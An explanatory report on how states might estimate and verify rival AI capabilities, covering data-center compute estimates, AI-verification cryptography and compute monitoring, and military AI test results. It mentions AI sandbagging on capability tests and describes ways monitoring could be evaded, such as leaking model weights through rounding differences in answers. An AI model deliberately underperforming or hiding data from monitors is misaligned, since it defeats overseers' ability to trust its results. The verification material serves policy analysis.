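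Epoch AI is a research group that studies the growth of AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts get from fans to computing capacity:

1. Estimate how much heat each cooling unit can remove, from its type, its size and the number of fans.
2. Multiply by the number of units, then subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment, such as lights. This gives the power available for computing.
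3. Use sales estimates to work out which chips the owner could have installed by the time the building opened.
4. Divide the power by what each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network.
5. Convert the chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

Analysts estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers at a Google data center in Omaha, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. But analysts have to identify the equipment correctly. They once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious outdoor fans, though one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

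Company statements can fill some gaps, though companies have reasons to exaggerate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with satellite images of the site. In April 2025 the builder said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. Images taken before the roof goes on can also help analysts estimate how many rows of racks a hall will hold.

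### How Epoch AI measured Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compared one of China's largest AI data centers with the largest in the world. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has built three groups of nearly identical three-storey buildings at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. One group has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so Cottier and Bye assumed it did not house powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

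Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured "ghosts" around some fans, a sign that those fans were turning. By August 2026 three of the four buildings seemed to be in use. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI also assumes that only about 76% of the racks are full, a rate reported for the wider development area. That lowers the estimate from 286 megawatts to about 217, and leaving out the fourth building lowers it further to 170.

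Because no image shows the chips themselves, Cottier and Bye inferred their number and type from estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100. They put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between 36,000 and 141,000.

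The evidence for the American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, is better. SpaceX stated the number of processors and their power use in a filing for investors, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) checks those figures against the site's cooling equipment and gas turbines. It estimates the site's computing capacity at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, which makes Horinger's about 7% as large. If the Colossus 2 figure is right, the uncertainty about Horinger widens that to between 3% and 13%, so Colossus 2 is far bigger even at the top of that range.

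The gap is smaller in power. Horinger uses 170 megawatts, 18% of Colossus 2's 946. Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt because Nvidia's chips are more efficient, so an analyst who knew only the power supply would overestimate the computing at Huawei's site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks an Amazon site used by Anthropic first, ahead of Colossus 2, with 1,037 megawatts.

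The estimate of Huawei's chips depends on knowing how many it can get, but Huawei has hidden some of its purchases. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that Huawei got around American sanctions by buying about $500 million of silicon wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company. The US government and private analysts acquired Huawei's Ascend chips and found that TSMC had made the silicon in every one.

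Sales figures can still put an upper limit on how much computing power a rival could be hiding. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Even if all of them had been hidden in one place, they would have amounted to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, less than Colossus 2 alone. Memory supply sets another limit, because AI chips need a special fast kind that China struggles to make. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. These limits cover Huawei's chips but not the Nvidia chips that China also has.

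National totals are less certain than estimates for single sites. Epoch AI's database covers roughly 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true share could be from 30% to 79%, and many small sites may be missing. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that published estimates of China's data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They count over 24 gigawatts across more than 1,000 Chinese sites, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States, but both totals include data centers that do no AI work.

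### Why is computing power a weak guide to military strength?

Analysts often can't tell who uses a data center, let alone for what. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a Chinese site with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger has, but says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. A site can also have several users, and Colossus 2 serves three companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that most chips probably aren't working on the most advanced models, so analysts can't assume that they are. The cooling fans at Horinger would look the same if Huawei's customers there switched from chatbots to targeting software.

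Better algorithms can also make up for fewer chips. If one developer needs only a quarter as much computing as another to train an equally good model, its 81,000 H100-equivalents will do the work of the other's 324,000. That fourfold difference is about as large as the gap between the low and high estimates for Horinger, and satellite images would not show it. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, cost much less to develop than leading American models. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites a report that the model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

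A state that steals a rival's model weights can skip the training. It still needs chips to run the model, and many models give better answers when they have more time to compute. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China's shortage of chips might therefore keep it from competing with the United States even if both had the same models.

How much this shortage matters depends on the task. Suppose two states have the same model, and each running copy needs ten H100s. A state with a million H100-equivalents can run 100,000 copies, while a state with 80,000 can run 8,000. Those 8,000 copies may be plenty for planning a single campaign, but the larger state can search millions of programs for security flaws more than 12 times as fast.

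H100-equivalents measure this advantage poorly because they count peak calculating speed, but running a model also depends on other features of the chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites Nvidia's H20, which scores low in H100-equivalents but runs trained models well. A count of data centers also misses the small models that run on cheap chips inside weapons.

### What do released models add?

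Anyone can test a model that a company has released, and if the company publishes the weights, a rival can run the model on its own computers as often as it likes. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so American analysts can measure those models directly, which tells them more about the models' quality than satellite images could.

But a released model shows only the least its developer can do. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. A Chinese analyst who judged American AI by what the public can use would underestimate it. The error would grow if a company held back a model for safety reasons, because its private models would improve while its public ones stayed the same. Outsiders may then think progress has slowed.

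Documents published with models also leave out a lot. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no indication of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. Analysts therefore often can't learn from these documents whether China can train its best models on Huawei chips. Public scores are also a poor guide to how a model performs after an army has retrained it.

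### Idle, convertible and flexible factories

A drone factory has no visible feature that indicates its capacity the way cooling fans do for a data center. To estimate a rival's dormant capacity, analysts have to look for tools, stocks of parts, power connections and trained workers, which differ between three kinds of plant. An idle arms plant was built to make weapons but has no current orders. A convertible civilian plant makes civilian goods and would need new equipment or a new layout to make weapons. In a flexible automated plant, robots and general-purpose machines can switch products when engineers load new instructions.

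| Sign | Idle arms plant | Convertible civilian plant | Flexible automated plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Specialised machines already inside | Deliveries of new machines before a switch | May not change |
| Stocks of inputs | Weapon parts or explosives in guarded stores | More parts than civilian sales explain | More parts than civilian sales explain |
| Power connection | Much larger than current use | Suits the civilian product | Suits either product |
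| Trained staff | A maintenance crew and a list of reservists | A full workforce, perhaps with military training courses | A few technicians and programmers |

An idle arms plant is the easiest kind to identify from inside. At Stepnogorsk, anyone who could enter could tell the plant's purpose from its lines for filling munitions. Analysts outside a plant may be able to observe only its deliveries, car park and power lines. A flexible plant, which can switch between products, is the hardest to identify because the only evidence of its military purpose may be a design file.

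Power connections are most useful when the new work needs much more electricity than the old. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* says Elon Musk's AI company filled a disused appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days, creating the first Colossus data center. An analyst would have learned little from the building alone, but the company had to bring in its own gas turbines. The Federation of American Scientists says aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35 of them, when the company had permits for 15.

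Turning the same factory over to drone assembly would have left fewer traces. Suppose a company assembles 10,000 small drones a month and each takes two hours of work. It would need 20,000 hours a month, or about 125 people working 160 hours each. They could fit into one ordinary warehouse or a dozen workshops, and they would need little more than benches, hand tools and battery chargers. In five months they could assemble 50,000 drones, as many as in the Shrike deliveries that began in July 2026.

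Drone parts are easier to track than the workshops that assemble them. Ukraine produced nearly two million drones in 2024, or about 5,500 a day. A typical small drone has four motors, so if all the drones had been of that type, they would have required almost eight million motors, or about 22,000 a day. Orders and shipments on that scale leave records with suppliers, shippers and customs officers. A rival that obtained those records could roughly estimate output even if it never found the workshops.

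Stocks of motors are weaker evidence of what a factory will make, because civilian drones use them too. Explosives have fewer civilian uses, and their owners usually store them separately behind earth banks for safety. But soldiers can attach explosives to drones near the front, so the drone factory may never hold any. The most informative part for military AI would be the guidance module. A shipment of 50,000 would suggest that someone was about to build many AI-guided weapons.

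### Can states see enough to deter by sabotage?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can deter each other from racing to build superintelligence. A state that tried would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centers. The three called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and argued that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. For the threat to work, rivals have to notice a dangerous project in time and leave harmless ones alone.

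In an AI Frontiers article, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rival states can verify each other's military AI capabilities. He argues that chips and data centers may be poor signs of progress, as DeepSeek's success suggests. A breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report it, and the work may be spread over many laboratories. Spying could itself provoke a crisis, because an agent who checks on a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

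Arnold worries about false alarms as much as missed warnings. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, for example, and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Suppose 10 of a rival's 100 large computing clusters are working on something dangerous. If analysts flag nine of those 10 but also wrongly flag nine of the other 90, half of any attacks on flagged clusters would hit harmless ones.

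Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt their proposals. They argue that without clear threats and some agreed transparency, frightened states would be even more likely to attack on a wrong guess. They also think monitoring rivals is easier than Arnold suggests, because the largest data centers are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and by most projections rivals would have months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence.

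This is a reasonable case for preferring MAIM to an unrestrained race, but anyone who makes it largely concedes Arnold's point that states may not see well enough to avoid mistakes. The Horinger estimate supports Hendrycks and Khoja on where the big data centers are and roughly how large they are, so a state would know what to attack, but it would have more trouble knowing when. The main activity they want to deter is AI systems designing their successors without human help, and a laboratory could start that on chips it already has, without changing the building.

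A rival would therefore need access to the laboratory's staff or its network. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might want AI companies not to adopt the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor their work. But hackers who can watch a laboratory's research may also be able to copy its model weights, so the company and its government have good reason to keep them out.

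## What can cryptography prove about a secret AI system?

A state may want to show a rival how capable its AI is, or that it is obeying a limit, without letting anyone copy the model weights. Cryptography lets the state prove one fact about a file or computation while keeping the rest secret. In 2026 such proofs became practical for models with hundreds of billions of weights, but they cover only the models and machines a state chooses to declare.

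### From fingerprints to proofs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, of, say, 256 bits. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash. With a good modern function, nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash, so if two hashes match, the files are the same. Both sides have to trust only the function, which is public. An ordinary processor can hash about a gigabyte a second, so one terabyte of weights takes less than 20 minutes.

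A cryptographic commitment lets a state lock in its choice of file without revealing the contents. The state adds a long random number to the model's weights, hashes the two together and publishes the result. It can't later substitute another model, because the hash wouldn't match. Without the random number, a rival that suspected the state of using an unmodified public model could hash the public file and check whether the hashes matched. A commitment doesn't show what is in the file, which could be a capable model or random noise.

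Commitments designed for use in more elaborate proofs take longer to compute. In tests on models with up to 13 billion parameters, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, committing to a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half, though the state would have to do it only once for each version.

A digital signature shows who issued a message. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key in a fraction of a millisecond. The verifier has to trust that nobody has stolen the private key. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the message is true. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a signed receipt from an AI company is only a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

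Attestation is a signed statement by a machine about what software or model it ran. A secure chip holds a private key that even its owner can't read. The chip hashes the software and weights as they load, then signs the hash. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes heavy calculation on Nvidia's Hopper chips as running at close to normal speed with this feature on, and data transfer as slowing down more. In 2024 the feature worked on only one Nvidia chip at a time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested seven production models on a machine with eight chips, but didn't examine whether the protection would withstand an attack.

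The verifier has to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and trust that nobody has tampered with the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that Nvidia did not design the feature to resist advanced physical attacks, which a government could easily attempt on chips in its own buildings. On Nvidia's B300 systems, attestation also doesn't yet cover the software that controls the switches between chips, according to *The Serialized Bridge*.

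A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, it could show that a committed model gave a certain answer to a certain question. The verifier does not need to trust the prover's chips.

Such proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Running a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a prover claims that A × B = C, where each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about a trillion steps. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and check whether A × (B × *r*) equals C × *r*, which takes about 300 million steps. If C is wrong anywhere, a random *r* will almost certainly expose the error. Proof systems apply related checks to numbers that the prover has committed to, and add random masks so that the verifier learns nothing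 about those numbers.

Proof times have fallen quickly. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took almost 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 32-billion-parameter model's work on 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for 6.4 cents. Proving the work still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights.

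Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters, at 111 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100. Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary server takes to read the same text. AI companies have their own reasons to pay for such proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions that the proofs could help a developer show that no insider has tampered with its model.

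Both systems' proofs cover a slightly altered version of the model. The systems replace its usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because AI chips round off decimals in ways that can vary from run to run. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86% of the time. The change lowered two other models' scores on standard tests by less than two percentage points. A state would have to deploy the whole-number version for the proof to apply to the model it uses.

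Re-running only part of the work takes less computation. The prover commits to a record of what it computed, the verifier picks some entries at random, and a machine that the verifier trusts repeats them. The amount of computation depends on the size of the sample, but the machine needs access to the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the work further. The prover commits to every intermediate value in a run, and the verifier checks a random path through the network from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. But the method is designed to catch provers that run a substantially different model, so it may miss small changes, and it reveals some of the numbers inside the model.

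### Proving a test score

Suppose state A has a language model that plans military supplies, and wants to show state B how good it is:

1. A publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. The two states choose 1,000 multiple-choice questions from a large pool. Each contributes a secret random number, having committed to it first, and the two numbers together determine the choice. Neither side can steer it.
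3. A runs the model on the questions and commits to the answers.
4. A produces a zero-knowledge proof of this statement: "I know weights that match the commitment, and a model with those weights answers 870 of these questions correctly."
5. B checks the proof on its own computer.

A has to commit before the draw, because otherwise it could train the model on the 1,000 questions. A could still train on the whole pool, so B might prefer to write the questions itself and keep them secret until A has committed.

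If each question has about 1,000 tokens and the answer is a single token, proving all the answers at FlashProve's speed would take about two and a half hours on one H100. Hiding which answers were right would need a further proof of the total, but adding up 1,000 marks takes very little computation compared with running the model. Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that standard proof systems hide a model's weights but not its architecture, so A would also have to reveal how many layers its model has and how they connect.

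| What B now knows | What B still doesn't know |
|---|---|
| A has a model that got 870 of the 1,000 questions right | Whether A has a better model |
| A fixed the weights before the draw | Whether A trained the model on similar questions |
| The model gave the answers without help from human experts | Whether A made the model score lower than it could |
| The model's architecture and size | How many copies A can run |
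| Whether a later proof is about the same weights | Whether A's forces use this model |

B also can't tell from the proof whether the score means anything in a war, or whether A replaced the model the next day.

If A is trying to deter B, it has no reason to fail questions on purpose, so B can treat its score of 870 as a minimum. But if A wants to show that a model is too weak to threaten anyone, B has to rule out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says ruling it out may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI. Cryptography doesn't help, because a valid proof would show only that the model really got the low score.

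Attestation could help show that A's forces use the model it tested. A secure chip in each machine would sign the hash of the model it was running, and B would compare this with the hash from the test. This problem is mostly solved in principle, but if the machine were a drone, B would have to rely on a chip inside an enemy weapon. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) adds that it would be very difficult to ensure that A didn't replace the chip when a war began.

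### Why won't rivals trust each other's chips?

If both states trusted one chip, they could skip most of the mathematics. The chip would run the test, sign the score and erase everything else. But the verifier fears that a chip made by the prover would sign false statements, and the prover fears that a chip made by the verifier would leak the model's weights.

Inspecting the chip may not settle either fear. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. They added no components and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the sabotage. A manufacturer could also put a different piece of silicon inside a familiar package. Taking a chip apart destroys it and doesn't prove that other chips are the same.

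Nuclear inspectors have struggled for decades to develop a trusted information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. One such system, CIVET, analysed radiation from a warhead and gave inspectors only a yes or a no. Its designers kept the hardware simple so that both sides could examine it. According to Cankaya, 30 years of work on such devices have failed to produce mutually trusted electronics for anything beyond extremely simple chips. AI chips are far more complex, and an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

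### Taps on the cables

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, has designed a system that needs no chip both sides trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe devices that monitor a data center's cables. Cankaya's own paper adds a sealed facility for checking what they record. The system would work like this:

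1. The prover puts a group of AI servers inside a guarded perimeter, so that information can enter and leave only through monitored cables.
2. A network tap on each cable hashes everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The prover stores the original data, with a log of what it was.
4. Later, perhaps years later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The prover feeds the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own data center. Computers there check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and look for violations.
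6. If the computers agree, the facility releases a minimal verdict to both sides.

The verifier relies on the taps, so the prover might suspect that they send out more than hashes. To address this, a splitter made of fused glass fibres gives the prover a copy of everything a tap sends. The prover can compute the hashes from its own records and compare them with this copy. Both sides can examine the splitter under a microscope, and it has no circuits where anything could be hidden.

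The tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light. To prevent this, the prover receives the hashes and sends them on with its own equipment. A second splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the prover didn't change them.

The sealed facility has at least three small clusters, including one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. All the clusters receive the same data, and nothing leaves the facility unless their verdicts match. To hide a violation, the prover would have to make the verifier's cluster give the wrong answer.

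Each side can even run the heavy calculations on fast chips it doesn't trust. A small, simple device gives the fast chip the inputs but not the result the prover claimed, then itself compares the chip's result with the claimed one. A sabotaged chip can't fake a match because it never receives the claimed result.

The facility also has to repeat each computation exactly. The way an AI chip rounds numbers can depend on how many requests it is handling at once, so the prover has to record that number along with the type of chip and the software. If the facility tolerated small differences, the prover could use them to hide messages in the model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three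 days.

The design also has to handle accidental errors. A stray particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory and make a hash fail to match, and a state that cheats could blame a real violation on such an error. Cankaya says the two states would need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. Nobody has yet tested the whole system on real hardware, though Cankaya and colleagues think developing a demonstration tap would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

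### How much can 300 checks prove?

Suppose a check always catches a violation. If *n* random checks of the prover's records find none, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 3/*n* of the records break the rules. That limit is 1% for 300 checks and 0.1% for 3,000. If a fraction *p* of the records break the rules, the chance that all *n* checks come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. If each check catches a violation only half the time, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

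The rule works the same for a thousand records or a trillion, so monitoring a very large data center takes little extra computing power. Cankaya considers 200,000 chips that handle about 17 billion requests a day. Even with zkLLM, the slow system from 2024, another 100 chips could prove about 10,800 randomly chosen answers a day from a 13-billion-parameter model. If all the proofs were valid, then by this rule violations would make up less than 0.028% of all answers.

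But 0.028% of 17 billion is almost five million requests, and an officer planning a forbidden cyberattack might need only 1,000. The chance that a day's sample would include any of those is less than one in 1,000. If the officer made 1,000 such requests every day for a year, the chance that at least one would be sampled during the year would be about 21%. Cankaya argues that this kind of risk can still deter a government that wants to keep its cheating secret, since one failed check could expose it. Whether it does depends on how much the government expects to gain from cheating.

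Sampling is much better at catching a secret training run, which keeps many chips busy for weeks. If the run accounts for 5% of the records, the chance that 300 checks all miss it is about two in ten million.

### Chips, cables and people

Petrie and colleagues would put the monitor beside the AI chip instead of on the cable. Their design, flexHEG, adds a "guarantee processor" to each chip, or to a small group of them, inside a tamper-proof case. This processor sees the data going in and out and signs statements about it. If anyone tries to open the case, it erases the signing key.

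Processors on thousands of chips could combine their records into a single claim, for example that training a model used less computing than an agreed limit. They could also block forbidden work, whereas Cankaya's taps can only help detect it afterwards.

With flexHEG, both sides would have to trust the same processor. Petrie and colleagues hope to earn that trust by publishing the design, supervising the factories and taking sample chips apart. Cankaya thinks rival governments will not accept any such chip, and urges researchers to give the idea much lower priority. States could add the taps to existing data centers, while flexHEG may need several years of development. But someone would have to guard every monitored building, and the taps don't stop a prover from sending radio signals or messages through the power lines.

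*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines both approaches in a scheme with six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The sensors help to find computing that is missing from the records. If a cluster's power use implies 100 units of computing and its records account for only 80, the verifier can ask about the other 20. States could start with the layers that depend on people, which need little new technology. However, these layers work only if someone who knows about a violation reveals it.

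The scheme is strongest when the layers fail independently. If each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. But a secret site with unregistered chips could evade the chip features, taps and sensors all at once. That would leave the three layers that depend on people, and all three would miss the violation one time in eight.

### Undeclared machines

A proof can show what one computer did, but it can't rule out other, hidden computers. Cankaya and colleagues' design doesn't cover hidden data centers, and Petrie and colleagues expect some groups of chips will always escape oversight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory, because few factories can make them. Tracking would help enforce a limit on the largest training runs, but it would do little to stop engineers from retraining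 a targeting model on a handful of chips.

Most of these schemes also test whether a state is complying with the rules, rather than how capable its AI is. Network taps could show that a cluster had run only approved models, but not how good those models were. Petrie and colleagues suggest that armies might want to prove what their systems can and can't do, to reassure rivals. But a state can have every computer it has declared verified and still keep its best military model on an undeclared one.

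### What do repeated answers give away?

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals the fact it proves, and a rival can combine many such facts. Suppose B learns that A's model got 870 of 1,000 questions right. B then asks for the score on the same test without question 17. If the new score is 869, the model got question 17 right. B could repeat this for every question to learn which ones the model got wrong, which for a targeting model would reveal the camouflage that defeats it.

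A can protect itself by limiting the number of tests, refusing tests that overlap, or rounding the scores. Rounding to the nearest 50, for example, would hide the result on most single questions, but B could no longer tell a score of 830 from one of 870.

A missing proof can also reveal information. A model running on ordinary chips sometimes gives a different answer from its whole-number version, and an honest prover then can't prove the answer it gave. Song, an independent researcher, shows that these failures depend on hidden numbers inside the model, so a rival that asks often enough can learn something about those numbers. Song proposes checking the ordinary arithmetic within a tolerance instead, but at the proposed default settings, a prover could skip almost half the work without failing the check.

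### If AI breaks the cryptography

Cryptography depends on some mathematical problems being too hard to solve, and AI may find shortcuts that human experts have missed. If an AI system discovered a way to halve the strength of the keys in a signature scheme that a treaty relied on, a state that had the attack might be able to forge attestations, and it would have a strong reason to keep the discovery secret.

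Each bit of a key's strength doubles an attacker's work. An attack that halved a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would therefore cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps, which no computer could complete, to 2⁶⁴, which a large cluster might manage.

An attack on a signature scheme might not affect Sable or FlashProve, which rely on hash functions. Solberg notes that Anthropic used a computer to check the mathematical proof that FlashProve's protocol is secure. But the proof can't rule out a new attack on the hash function, and Anthropic hasn't proved that the programs running the protocol are correct, though it has tested them.

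States could sign each record with two unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break both. Secrets are harder to protect, because a rival can keep old commitments and proofs for years and attack them later with better AI. Breaking some schemes could expose the model's weights.

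## Do test results predict performance in combat?

A cryptographic proof can establish that a model earned its test score, but a rival wants to know about combat effectiveness, meaning how well a force achieves its aims against an enemy that adapts. Even an authentic score doesn't measure this directly, because the model is one part of a weapon, which fights as part of a unit within a larger campaign.

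### From 95% to 32%

Suppose state A proves that its targeting model recognises 95% of the armoured vehicles in a fair set of pictures. A drone that carries the model also has to launch, keep its data link to the operator and do enough damage when it hits:

| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The drone launches and flies properly | 80% | 80% |
| The data link survives jamming | 60% | 48% |
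| The model recognises the target | 95% | 46% |
| The hit disables the target | 70% | 32% |

The model's recognition score has little effect on a drone's overall chance of disabling a vehicle. A perfect model would raise that chance from 32% to 34%, while a data link that survived 90% of the time would raise it to 48%. A rival that knew only the recognition score might expect one drone to be enough for almost any vehicle, but A would need six drones for a 90% chance of disabling it.

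Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one still holds after the earlier steps have succeeded. In war, difficulties tend to occur together, because an enemy who is good at jamming is probably good at camouflage too. If recognition fell to 60% against such an enemy, the overall figure would drop to 20%.

A unit with 100 of these drones would disable 32 vehicles if its scouts found a separate target for each drone. If they found only 50 targets, and the crews sent one drone at each, the unit would disable 16. Whether 16 vehicles matter depends on the campaign. They might be carrying the fuel for an offensive, or the enemy might replace them overnight. The enemy will also react, for example by driving at night or hanging nets over the roads, which will change the figures in the table.

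Engineers can test a model on pictures in an afternoon and a drone on a firing range in a week. Armies test units in exercises a few times a year. But nobody can rehearse a whole campaign against an enemy who is really trying to win.

### AI pilots

AI pilots for fighter aircraft have been slow to progress from success in simulators towards combat. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, first had AI agents fly simulated F-16s against human pilots. The agents won all five times, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). But their developers had not yet trained them to follow safety guidelines. A simulated collision does no real damage, so some of the agents' advantage may have come from flying in ways no air force would allow.

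Live dogfights followed in 2023 between the X-62A, a modified F-16 under AI control, and ordinary F-16s with human pilots. The team made more than 100,000 changes to lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but never had to take over. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* notes that the Air Force did not reveal who won. Rivals therefore learned that an AI agent could fly a real dogfight safely, but not how likely it was to win.

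AI now routinely flies mock dogfights, and the next step is combat beyond visual range (Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, 2026). In July 2026, DARPA announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a switch that lets the pilot take back control (DARPA, 2026). The programme's manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of a modern war.

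Two other trials tested more of the steps in an air engagement. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the X-62 used its own infrared sensor data to guide itself into position to intercept a live T-38 jet. In Sweden, Saab's agents trained for millions of simulated flight hours and then flew a Gripen E fighter in long-range combat scenarios. *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (Halldale, 2026) reports Saab's view that this validated the agents' skill under real flight conditions, but gives no win rate. Mock battles also leave out missiles that miss and opponents who have spent months looking for the agent's weaknesses.

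### Measured hit rates in Ukraine

Ukraine's drones do face such an opponent. CSIS reported that strike success rose from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that crews with autonomous navigation could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These findings are consistent, since a crew needs about eight drones on average for one success at a 12% success rate and fewer than two at 75%. But success here means landing within a "reasonable radius", so a drone that explodes beside a tank could count even if the tank can still drive.

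Other sources give different baseline hit rates. A Ukrainian manufacturer told the Kyiv Independent that, according to preliminary results, one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% with his company's modules. An unnamed Ukrainian official said in 2024 that manually controlled drones hit their targets 30–50% of the time, according to a Reuters report cited in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. If the official was right, a 75% hit rate is 1.5 to 2.5 times the manual rate, not four times.

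The sources may be counting different things. Say a brigade launches 100 drones, 20 crash on the way and 40 hit. Its hit rate is 40% if every launched drone counts, or 50% if only those that arrived count. Neither figure covers the search, because a pilot still has to find the target and lock on to it. The first crews to receive a new module may also be the best ones. A fair comparison would have similar crews attack similar targets in the same weeks, with and without the module. The published figures come from interviews, a manufacturer and an official, not from such a comparison.

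The improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a team that flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, which the pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) complained, among other things, that jamming could easily cut the link to the pilot.

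Axe (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI has since largely solved this problem, because a drone can now finish its attack after losing contact. Short-range drones got this kind of guidance on a large scale in 2025. Longer-range ones followed in 2026, and that spring they began to hit Russian supply convoys as far as 150 miles behind the front. In the worked example, this would be like raising the 60% for the data link. A rival that knew the model's recognition score exactly could still have missed the change.

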